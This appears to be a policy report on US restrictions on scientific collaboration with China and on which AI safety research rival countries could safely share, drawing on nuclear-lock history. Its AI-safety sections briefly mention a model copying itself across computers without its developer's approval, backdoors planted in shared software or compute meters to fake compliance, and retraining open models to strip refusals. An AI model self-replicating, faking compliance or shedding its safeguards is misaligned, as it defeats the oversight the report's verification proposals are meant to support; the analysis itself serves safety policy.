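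The committee argues that Chinese partners differ from Canadian ones, for example, because the Chinese state directs their work. It cites government guidance that encourages Chinese students abroad to do research for Chinese organisations, use foreign laboratories' equipment to support technology at home and file patents in China for discoveries they made elsewhere. According to a 2018 analysis, 18,000 people took part in more than 7,000 projects under one such programme. The guidance is good evidence of what Beijing wants but weaker evidence of what an ordinary co-author does, because a scientist can take a government's money or praise without giving it anything secret.

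### From a joint paper to a weapon

A joint paper helps the Chinese military only if the Chinese authors learn something they could not easily have read or worked out themselves, and that knowledge then reaches people who can use it in a weapon. The table shows what the evidence establishes in the main cases.

| Case | What the sources document | What they allege or infer |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision processes | A joint paper; Navy, Army and NASA funding; Beihang's work on drones and rockets | Uses in autonomous weapons and cyber defence |
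| Cloaking at Duke | A Chinese student in the laboratory; joint work with a laboratory in China | Transfer of proprietary research; use on the J-20 |
| Twelve-year materials partnership | Chinese documents that credit it with helping weapons development | How much the American's work contributed |
| Nitrogen chemistry | Joint research with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory | Better explosives and progress on nuclear weapons |
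| Tracking research with Zhejiang Lab | Joint papers; American funding; the laboratory's military partners | Use in monitoring protests |

In both AI cases, the evidence consists only of the joint paper and the partner's other activities. Harm could still have occurred, because a weapons programme has no reason to disclose that it used an idea from joint research. Public evidence would therefore be scarce even if such use were common. A government may reasonably restrict some work because of the risk, without waiting for proof. It should then also consider how likely the harm is and how much the restriction would hinder research, neither of which can be measured by counting papers.

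Criminal investigations should have turned up better evidence, because investigators can read emails and bank records. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but among academics it mostly pursued failures to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications. It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen. In *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, concluded that there was very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. The department dropped the programme's name in February 2022.

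Supporters of the restrictions can reply that prosecutors look for crimes, while most of the work that worries the committee was legal. But if so, the China Initiative was badly suited to the danger, and it harmed many scientists who had done nothing illegal.

### What American scientists lost

In August 2018, the director of the NIH wrote to American universities about undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, the resulting investigations had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the known cases concerned China. Some of the scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

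Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied a broader group of scientists. They compared two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. They tested whether the gap between the groups changed after 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that they would otherwise have followed similar trends.

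The scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than the comparison predicted, and citations to their biomedical work fell by about 10%. The drop in papers is small, about one every eight years for a scientist who normally published six a year. The drop in citations is much larger and suggests the papers became less influential.

Part of that loss may come from having fewer Chinese readers. A 2024 study by Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese authors cited American authors less after 2018. Americans with colleagues in China probably had more Chinese readers to lose, so their citations could fall even if their work was as good as before.

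Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, who described losing NIH money and access to Chinese students and collaborators, and being afraid to start new projects with China. Since new projects take years to produce papers, the full effect may be larger than the effect measured up to 2021.

The effect on grants seems to be larger. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Chinese universities and Northwestern University in Illinois, covers science and engineering as a whole. It matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other countries. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than would be expected based on the comparison group. Their funding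 from all sources fell by 10.8%, but that estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

Scientists with Chinese co-authors were also more likely to stop publishing altogether. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still active, compared with 95% of the others, a difference of about 200 people in a group of 6,926. These departures were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and physics, where the United States most wants to stay ahead of China.

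Some scientists protected their grants by changing topics. The government arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. He then moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found that scientists who changed topics generally lost less funding. But changing topics did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent or junior scientists, and in the fields that had lost the most people, scientists who changed topics lost even more funding.

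The study selected scientists based on papers they had written by 2013, when the two governments were still encouraging such work. This weakens the argument, which supporters of the restrictions might make, that agencies were right to be more careful with these grants. The study also does not show that the agencies rejected more applications, because many scientists may have stopped applying.

### Fear, students and return to China

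*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of all respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about working with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

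These percentages are probably too high. Xie and colleagues warn that their sample was not random and that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest, and people who felt threatened had more reason to answer. The pandemic also makes the results hard to interpret. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67% chose government investigations, but 65% chose anti-Asian hatred and violence, which had worsened since COVID-19 began.

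Respondents' reasons for avoiding grants are more clearly linked to policy. Of the 445 who intended to avoid them, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Much of this chilling effect therefore came from paperwork rather than a ban.

A larger survey, conducted by Lee and Li in 2021 and reported in *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,949 scientists of all backgrounds at leading American universities. Of those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early, and the most common reason was to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative.

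Fewer people left than said they had considered leaving. Xie and colleagues tracked scientists' moves using the affiliations listed on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, junior scientists of Chinese origin were returning to China at four to five times the rate of 2005 to 2010, and by 2021 at five to six times that rate, except in the life sciences. The rise began long before the China Initiative, so the initiative can explain at most the later acceleration. The total number who left was still very small compared with the number who stayed, but it included Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, to lead an AI institute at Peking University.

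Students may matter more in the long run. Xie and colleagues report that about 87% of Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in science and engineering stay in the United States, so losing a student usually means losing a future employee too. Flynn and colleagues found that the China Initiative reduced the number of Chinese students enrolling in American doctoral programmes. A computer science professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that it is now very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. A supporter of the restrictions could rightly answer that fewer Chinese students also means fewer chances for another case like Duke's, but turning away a whole class of applicants to stop a few of them is a large loss for research.

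Critics of the China Initiative say that it singled people out by ethnicity. The House Select Committee on the CCP replies that Beijing is the one singling people out, through programmes that target people of Chinese heritage abroad, and that Washington investigates only their conduct. Both accounts can be true. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, the NIH director appointed in 2023, accepted that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian researchers.

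### What Chinese scientists lost

Aghion and colleagues used a similar design to study scientists in China. They compared 23,662 who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012 with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by about 6% and their papers in the most cited journals by about 9%, relative to the second group.

They had no trouble finding new co-authors outside the United States, but these co-authors had weaker publication records. They also kept their old American partners but found fewer new ones, as happened in the Russian case after 2022. The losses were greatest among the best Chinese researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

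An American who wants to slow China's progress might welcome these results. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the decline in joint work reduced China's output in top journals by about 12,000 papers in 2021, when it published about 60,000. But this estimate is rough, because they applied the losses of the scientists they studied to the whole country. They also attributed the entire decline in joint papers after 2018 to the restrictions, though the pandemic probably caused some of it. Li and Wang, using a similar design, found a considerably smaller effect on Chinese researchers.

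Even by the high estimate, the restrictions reduced China's total publications by only about 4% and did not stop their upward trend. Aghion and colleagues therefore call the effect on national output relatively modest. Any military benefit to the United States is even less certain, because the study's data cover chemistry, medicine and farming as well as weapons-related fields.

### Why joint work peaked in 2019

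Marina Zhang's finding that joint American and Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019 is based on 1.4 million publications spanning 25 years. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI)'s *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports the same peak for 74 critical technologies combined, based on more than 7 million papers. ASPI is a think tank that has long warned about research ties with the Chinese military. Americans were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in these fields in 2016, and are now involved in slightly more than a quarter.

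The decline looks steeper when ASPI adjusts for the growth of research. It divides the weighted number of joint papers, *C*, by the geometric average of the two countries' total output, *R*:

*I* = *C* / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Suppose each country publishes 100 papers and ten of them are joint. The intensity *I* is 10/100, or 0.10. If China's output grows to 400 while everything else stays the same, the intensity halves to 10/200, or 0.05, even though nobody has ended a collaboration. China's share of world output in ASPI's data rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%, so some of the fall in intensity reflects China's own growth. But the number of joint papers has also fallen since 2019, which growth cannot explain.

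The pandemic is harder to rule out. China closed its borders soon after the peak, and laboratories everywhere shut for months. The best evidence that policy also mattered is a comparison with Europe. According to Aghion and colleagues, the American share of Chinese scientists' co-authors began to fall sharply in 2018, while the European share kept rising. Europeans could not visit China during the pandemic either, and China's growth gave its scientists more domestic partners whether they had previously worked with Americans or Europeans.

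Jia and colleagues found that the American scientists' losses began in 2019, before the pandemic, and were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and on China. The pandemic is unlikely to have produced that pattern, so policy probably explains a good part of the decline, though no study has estimated how much. These results are not specific to AI, and they cannot separate the effects of the China Initiative from those of the NIH investigations and other American measures that began at about the same time.

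It is also unclear whether the restrictions reduced the most dangerous work. *From Innovation to Weaponization*, by the commercial intelligence firm Strider, counts papers that Americans wrote with research institutes linked to the PLA. It found that such work had "modestly declined since 2019 but remains high", with more than 500 American institutions taking part since 2017. If ASPI and Strider are both right, ordinary collaboration may have fallen at least as much as collaboration with the military. The comparison is rough because the two use different methods, but it suggests that fear may have been just as likely to make scientists give up innocent civilian projects as projects with military partners.

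### Who learns more from whom?

American scientists once had more to teach than their Chinese colleagues, and on average they may still. Aghion and colleagues found that about half of China's papers in top journals had an author with a present or past American affiliation, while about a third of America's had one with a Chinese affiliation. When Chinese scientists lost an American co-author on a four-person paper, they lost roughly a whole paper, not a quarter of one. This supports the committee's view that China gains a great deal from joint work, but the share of American papers with Chinese-affiliated authors makes it hard to call the partnership one-sided.

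The balance in AI has moved towards China. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, published 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40% of them had a corresponding author in China. The share or the number of such articles had doubled since 2020. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers invented the type of neural network behind today's models, but that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen have since changed how others in the industry work.

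The committee objects that access is unequal. China has restricted foreign use of its largest database of academic papers, while Chinese scientists can read American research freely. The complaint is reasonable for engineering fields where much of the work appears only in Chinese, but weaker for AI, because leading Chinese researchers publish in English at conferences such as NeurIPS and several Chinese companies release their models. Access to data and laboratories in China is a better example of the inequality, especially given the country's data and export laws.

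Americans may also fail to use the Chinese research they can read. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants* that chemistry papers by Chinese scientists receive 28% fewer citations from American researchers than papers of similar quality from other countries. The gap was smaller only for Chinese researchers with unusually deep American networks. If the same is true in AI, an American who stops working with Chinese colleagues may lose the people who would have told her which of thousands of new papers to read. The boycott after the First World War did the most damage to scientists who had relied on the best foreign research, and more of it now comes from China.

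A government that wants the best medicines should care about the total loss, while one that fears a war may accept a loss at home if its rival loses more. The 10% American loss in citations and the 6% Chinese loss don't show which country lost more, because Jia and colleagues studied only American life scientists, and Aghion and colleagues studied many fields in China. China's total loss may well have been larger, because in 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers were working with Americans, compared with 99,000 Americans working with Chinese partners.

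### Would narrower restrictions be enough?

The committee's own counts suggest that a ban on work with China's defence base would still allow much collaboration. About half of the papers supported by the Defense Department, and about half of those supported by the Energy Department, had no partner in that base. The ban would still be broad, because the committee counts whole universities as part of that base.

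A much narrower ban is possible. California Insider's *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* describes an American study limited to 45 laboratories that the Chinese government recognises as key defence laboratories and that have worked with Americans. Staff at one of them, a metallurgy laboratory at Central South University in Changsha, wrote 285 articles with American researchers in five years. A rule that named this laboratory would cover work with an obvious military connection and leave the university's linguists free to collaborate.

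The objection to short lists is that institutions can get round them. Almost all of the 45 laboratories have removed "defense" from their official English names. Under military-civil fusion, a listed laboratory might also move a project to a civilian department in the same institution. The government would have to keep the list up to date, and universities would still need someone who reads Chinese to check a partner's real affiliation. But checking 45 laboratories is still much easier than checking every university in China.

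An American ban also applies only to Americans. After the United States, Britain and the European Union produce the most papers with Chinese co-authors, according to MERICS, a German think tank on China. The Chinese scientists whom Aghion and colleagues studied quickly replaced their American partners, though with less accomplished ones. Allies are more likely to copy a ban on working with defence laboratories than one covering nearly all Chinese universities, because it would restrict their own scientists less.

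The Quincy Institute favours "smart openness", a middle course in which the government manages the risks of collaboration without giving up its benefits. ASPI, which is much more suspicious of China, thinks the restrictions are having an effect but warns that they could cut American allies off from new centres of innovation. It recommends rebuilding ties through trusted networks, which would still exclude many Chinese institutions.

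Narrow rules will keep most of the benefit only if scientists believe they are narrow. The China Initiative charged about two dozen academics, but the losses were spread across tens of thousands of scientists who had only written papers with someone in China. A shorter list would not reassure a professor who fears that a forgotten visiting post will lead to a criminal charge. A clear disclosure form and a chance to correct honest mistakes would probably help her more, and the government would still learn about the post.

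## Which AI safety research could rivals share?

Rivals could most safely share methods for checking each other's claims about AI systems, and common procedures for handling risks and accidents. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which compares four areas of AI safety research (technical work to make AI systems reliable and controllable, test them for dangerous abilities and check claims about them). They consider joint tests and shared computing facilities riskier. Nuclear history partly supports this ranking, but it also suggests that cooperating on the safest subjects may do little to build the trust scientists need to cooperate on harder ones.

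### How safety work can help a rival

Many methods that make an AI system safer also make it more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people prefer. The model then gives fewer dangerous answers, but it also gets better at following instructions, which would be as useful to an army as to a bank. A country that shares such a method may therefore improve its rival's AI.

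Tests for dangerous abilities raise a similar problem. Testers need to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to bring out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models. If American testers found a similar trick that made a model better at planning cyberattacks, Chinese colleagues could use it to test their own model or to plan better attacks. Even the test score could help developers see whether they were getting closer to the ability they wanted.

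Other safety research depends on secrets unrelated to AI. To estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak, and few governments would tell a rival that.

But each country also has an interest in preventing failures in the other's AI systems. If a Chinese model began copying itself from computer to computer without its developer's approval, it could spread to other countries. Many American start-ups already build on Chinese open models, so a flaw in one of those models could affect them too. Neither country would gain if the other's software started a war by mistake, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

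American and Chinese scientists have also worked together on AI safety for years. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and was still the largest in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. But Americans did most of their safety research without a foreign co-author.

### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of rivals working together in each area. The research might advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, which a country may not want if it hopes to keep such gains for itself or thinks nobody should have them. It might help the rival catch up. It might expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, such as the power grid. Or it might give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way into a system) in software that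 both sides use.

The table shows their grades.

| Area | Advances the most capable AI | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
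| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

**Protocols** are written procedures and standards, such as rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They are the best suited to sharing because writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. The partners can leave out subjects that touch on national security, and neither needs access to the other's AI systems. The main danger is that a country uses the process for its own advantage. For example, countries are supposed to prefer international standards to domestic ones under world trade rules, and China has used this to make foreign companies follow telecommunications standards that Chinese firms had promoted and benefited from. Bucknall and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions.

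**Verification mechanisms** are technical methods for checking another party's claim about its AI systems or computing without seeing the secrets behind it. They are nearly as suitable for sharing, because checking a claim about a system does not usually improve the system. Some mathematical checks could reveal properties of a model that its developers had not known about, but partners can avoid those checks. Collaborating on hardware is harder, because engineers may need to know how AI chips work to design a tamper-proof meter for them, and an inspector who visits a data centre will also see its security systems. A partner could also build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

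**Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They measure a system without improving it, but testers' elicitation techniques can help a rival. Tests for biological, nuclear or cyber dangers also contain much expert knowledge. The risk of deliberate harm depends on how the groups work together. If they only write test questions together, there is little to sabotage, but a joint test may require one side to give the other access to its model.

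**Infrastructure**, meaning shared computers and software for safety research, has the worst grades because it has so many uses. If the partners built a computing centre for safety experiments, as European countries built CERN for physics, one of them could use it to train a model for cyberattacks. The others might notice, though, since they would be using the same machines. Some shared software carries much less risk, including Inspect, the British government AI safety institute's package for running AI tests.

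Every area gets a grade of moderate or better, and Bucknall and colleagues do not say that rivals should avoid the two areas with lower grades. They call the grades preliminary. The grades reflect researchers' judgement rather than measured harm from past projects.

The grades also depend on which projects are being considered. Bucknall and colleagues assume that partners working on protocols and verification will avoid the sensitive parts, but they give evaluations a moderate grade because of tests for weapons and cyberattacks, which partners could also avoid. A joint test of whether models give false medical advice in English and Mandarin would probably be safer than jointly designing a security chip, even though evaluation ranks below verification. Each side would also improve the test because it knows its own language best. A government should therefore use the table as a starting point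 and judge the project itself.

Another limitation is that the framework weighs only the risks, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. A protocol may carry almost no risk because it is too vague to require anyone to change anything.

### Checking how much computing power a rival has used

Suppose the United States and China agreed to notify each other before training any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in China's draft export controls. Each would want to check that the other was keeping its promise. The number of operations *C* in a training run depends on the number of chips *n*, the maximum speed of each chip *s*, the share of that speed they actually reach *u* and the running time *t*:

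*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *t*

A hypothetical data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would perform about 6.9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days and cross the threshold after about 145 days. To check this, an inspector would have to confirm the number of chips, their maximum speed, the percentage of it used and the running time. None of these would reveal the model's code, its training data or the methods that made it work, which is why Bucknall and colleagues use this kind of check as an example of low-risk verification.

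The numbers are hard to verify because the developer might tamper with the meter or train partly on chips it had not declared. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest backing up the meters with other checks, such as random inspections of chip shipments, and warn that the technology is still at an early stage.

This problem gives rivals a good reason to do the research together. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have much faith in a meter that the other had designed alone. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 dealt with a similar problem. It let its members fly over each other's territory with cameras and other sensors, but only certified ones with a fixed resolution. The country below could also inspect the aircraft before it took off, so each side knew in advance what the other would be able to see.

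### Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident

Suppose an AI system meant to test one company's software gets into another company's network, and an engineer stops it before it does any damage. An American regulator might call this a serious incident, while a Chinese regulator might consider it a near miss that doesn't need to be reported abroad. Disagreements like this would make the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 much less useful.

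The protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend include a common definition of an AI incident. It would settle which kinds of event to report, how serious they must be, what information to pass on and who should receive it, so that countries could compare their records. Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. Scientists from rival countries could write the definition without discussing how any particular model works.

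RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary published three months before the Bucknall study, also favours incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. But it is more cautious about technical work, warning that the United States could advance China's AI while helping to make it safer. It suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be the safer choice, which would presumably rule out designing a computing meter together.

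RAND's approach protects secrets better, but reporting without verification depends on trust. If China reported no incidents for a year, American officials would not know whether its systems had worked well or its companies had kept quiet. Nor could they confirm a claim that a dangerous model had never left its developer's computers. Protocols and verification are therefore more useful together than alone.

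### Removing dangerous knowledge from open models

The framework can also help with research that Bucknall and colleagues do not discuss, such as work on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models whose weights anyone may download. Developers can train such a model to refuse questions about making a biological weapon, but a user can retrain it to answer them. Filtering the most dangerous texts out of the training data may be a more durable protection, because the model then contains less dangerous knowledge. American and Chinese companies both release open models, so both countries would benefit from a good filter.

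This research would probably do little to advance the most capable AI, because its purpose is to remove knowledge from models. It could help a rival somewhat, since a program that finds dangerous texts to delete could also collect them. The risk of exposing secrets seems at least moderate. To build the filter, experts must decide which facts matter most for making a weapon, and a government laboratory's list of those facts would show what that government knows. A partner could also deliberately leave a gap in the filter. On these grounds, the research would rank close to evaluations.

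Scientists could reduce most of these risks by splitting the project. They could develop the filter together on a harmless subject, for example by removing everything about chess openings from a small model's training data, and then measure how much retraining the model needs to learn them. Each country would later use the method at home with its own secret list of dangerous texts. The joint part would be nearly as safe as writing a protocol, though neither side could be sure that the other's list was any good.

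### Locks on nuclear warheads

The best-known example of a country helping its rival with safety comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of its permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that stop anyone without the code from detonating a warhead. The United States reasoned that a rogue Soviet officer or a thief with a working warhead could start a war that neither government wanted.

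The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 study of when safety technology can pass between nuclear rivals. Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on his work, say the Americans could share the locks because both sides clearly benefited and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The Soviets could then build their own version from the idea.

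Jeffrey Ding argues that more complex safety technology is harder to share because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully write it down. Engineers can teach it to foreign colleagues only by working with them for a long time. Both governments have to permit that contact, and the engineers have to trust each other enough to be frank.

China also asked for American help with locks for nuclear weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the request in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Harold Agnew, an earlier director, received it in the early 1980s while visiting China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, and he passed it on to Washington. Agnew said the Energy Department refused because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow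 it. That reading seems doubtful, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to build them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists again showed interest in working with Americans on warhead safety. Hecker and his colleagues thought the work was needed. They concluded in 1994 that China relied mainly on careful handling to prevent accidents, and that its warheads apparently lacked some of the protection built into American ones. But the US government did not help with the locks this time either.

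Jeffrey Ding attributes the difference from the Soviet case to the technology and to the lack of close ties between the experts. Modern locks were far more complex than those of the early 1960s, so useful help would have required much more than explaining an idea. Hecker emphasises politics, writing that most of Washington was worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Both explanations can be true, because suspicion matters more when the help would reveal more.

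The refusal may not have kept the locks from China. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped China with them. If so, Washington protected its secrets but lost a chance to learn how well China controlled its weapons.

### The laboratory programmes with Russia and China

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, American officials feared that Russian nuclear material would be lost or stolen. The American weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began working directly with their Russian counterparts to keep it safe. Hecker first visited the Russian institutes in 1992. In his experience, joint work on basic science opened the way to more sensitive subjects, including nuclear terrorism. It also helped that the two sides met as equals. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so each had plenty to learn from the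 other.

Hecker wanted to do something similar with China, which had carried out only about 45 tests. In 1994 he recommended starting with nuclear materials protection, weapons safety and scientific research, and he called research "always the best place to start to build trust". The State Department allowed only a narrow programme on safeguards and non-proliferation, and officials from six agencies supervised it. In June 1998 the two sides held a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how to guard and account for nuclear materials.

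This was useful, and they could hardly have chosen a safer subject. But it involved few of the people who designed China's warheads. Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked in that field. Hecker says the Americans lost the close ties they had built with the others.

In 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads, and the laboratories stopped cooperating even though the programme dealt with a safe subject. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified information through espionage. It also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts with China, because those contacts could help with safety and non-proliferation. Hecker says the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos have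 never been proven, but he is hardly neutral because he ran the laboratory for most of the period in question.

When the George W. Bush administration tried to revive the programme, a Chinese general asked for a letter from the Energy Department saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials would write that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. The Chinese weapons scientists felt humiliated by the suggestion that they had stolen their achievements, and they would not resume without the letter. Work with China's civilian institutes continued, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics it helped secure radioactive materials at 11 facilities near the venues.

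Contacts between experts have outlasted the official programmes. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University project on nuclear security that ran from 2014 to 2020 and built on long relationships between American and Chinese scientists. Official work on nuclear security has since stalled, but in July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, helped bring experts from both countries together near Beijing for a Track 2 dialogue that has met several times since 2018 (NTI, 2026).

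This history also gives some support to worries about espionage. Agnew brought rock samples home from the Chinese test site so that Los Alamos could analyse them. Of the five Americans who visited the site in 1990, three worked with American intelligence on foreign weapons. Hu said frankly that working with Americans on basic science would help China improve its own basic science more cheaply. Both sides understood this, and apparently thought they gained more than they gave away.

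### Should rivals begin with the safest subject?

Bucknall and colleagues identify the subjects where cooperation carries the least risk, and a cautious government would naturally begin there. Hecker's experience with Russia suggests otherwise. He wanted the two sides to get to know each other through basic science before moving on to warhead safety. American officials insisted on safeguards, and the resulting programme was safe but never expanded.

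The same could happen with AI. If the two governments agreed only on a definition of an AI incident, officials could classify the next accident, but the engineers handling it might never have met. If Jeffrey Ding is right about tacit knowledge, they could not quickly make up for this by exchanging documents. RAND accepts part of this argument. It prefers to avoid technical subjects for now, but says the warhead locks show that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation.

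Research on verification may be the best compromise. To design a verification meter that both governments trusted, American and Chinese engineers would have to work together for years, probably testing each other's designs and arguing about how someone might cheat. They would get to know each other, as the nuclear scientists did, without building an AI model together. A protocol would be safer still to work on, but diplomats could write much of it without the engineers.

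### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The Soviet Union could adopt the American idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons without gaining a more powerful bomb, although a government may deploy weapons more freely if it trusts its control over them. In AI, safety features often make the system itself more powerful. If an American laboratory found a way to stop AI systems from making mistakes during long tasks, Chinese developers could use it to build a much better system for any purpose, including war. The computing meter is one of the few AI safety methods that can be separated from the product as neatly as a lock from a warhead.

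The nuclear weapons laboratories belonged to governments, and a letter from a senior official was enough to start or stop a programme. Private companies, however, build most of the leading AI models and compete to sell them. Two governments could agree to share a safety method, only for the company that owned it to refuse. On the other hand, AI researchers can reach each other far more easily than weapons scientists could, and an American can download a Chinese open model and test it without asking anyone.

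AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons do. A warhead may stay in service for decades, so its designers can spend years learning how to protect it. A method for testing today's AI models may be useless in two years, and friendships between engineers may take longer than that to form. This makes it riskier to wait for a crisis before starting to cooperate.

A rival's AI work is also harder to monitor than its nuclear weapons work. Distant instruments can detect an underground nuclear test, and inspectors can weigh and measure uranium. A training run produces no seismic signal, and someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks. Verification is therefore both more necessary and less advanced for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

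The United States and China are now much closer in AI capability than they were in nuclear weapons in the 1990s. In that respect they are more like the American and Russian laboratories, which could learn from each other. This makes cooperation fairer and weakens the fear that one side would do all the learning. But it may also make each government more reluctant to share, because even a small advantage could decide who is ahead.

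## How would the restrictions apply to joint AI safety research?

The main US restrictions apply to AI safety research much as they apply to other AI research. An American professor can usually write about testing methods with a Chinese colleague whose university is not on a restriction list, but arranging a joint test of a company's unreleased model would be far harder. The two governments have started talks on AI safety, but the talks do not change what the professor may do.

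### Channels between scientists

Several channels already connect Chinese and Western safety researchers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by the international relations graduate Yaqi Li, describes most of those in the table.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, since 2019 | Experts from a Washington think tank and a Beijing university | A glossary of AI terms |
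| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Leading AI scientists from China and the West | Joint statements, including five "red lines" |
| Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, with the Carnegie Endowment | Policy researchers | Joint papers on AI safety |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists, with advisers nominated by governments | Reviews of published evidence |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | 88 signatories from 11 countries | A list of research priorities |
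| US-China government dialogue, 2026 | Senior officials | An agreement to set up an incident channel |

The Brookings–Tsinghua Track 2 dialogue has held twelve rounds, continuing through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Private foundations fund it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. Its glossary, last updated in January 2026, gives American and Chinese definitions side by side without merging them. In an emergency, if a Chinese official reported that a model had shown an "autonomous capability", an American could use the glossary to check what Chinese experts usually mean by that.

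The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met five times. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI, including copying itself autonomously and helping to develop weapons. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed deception by AI systems. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, took part.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. The American and Chinese governments were among those that nominated advisers. Li writes that AI has no equivalent of the United Nations' climate panel. The safety report comes closest, but no permanent body of governments backs it.

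Links between official safety bodies are weaker. In February 2025 Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which includes two agencies with direct government ties. The Carnegie Endowment calls it a "loose coalition". In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The more recent contact that Li describes was an unofficial meeting in March 2026, when researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American group that convenes the International Dialogues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare their countries' rules for advanced AI.

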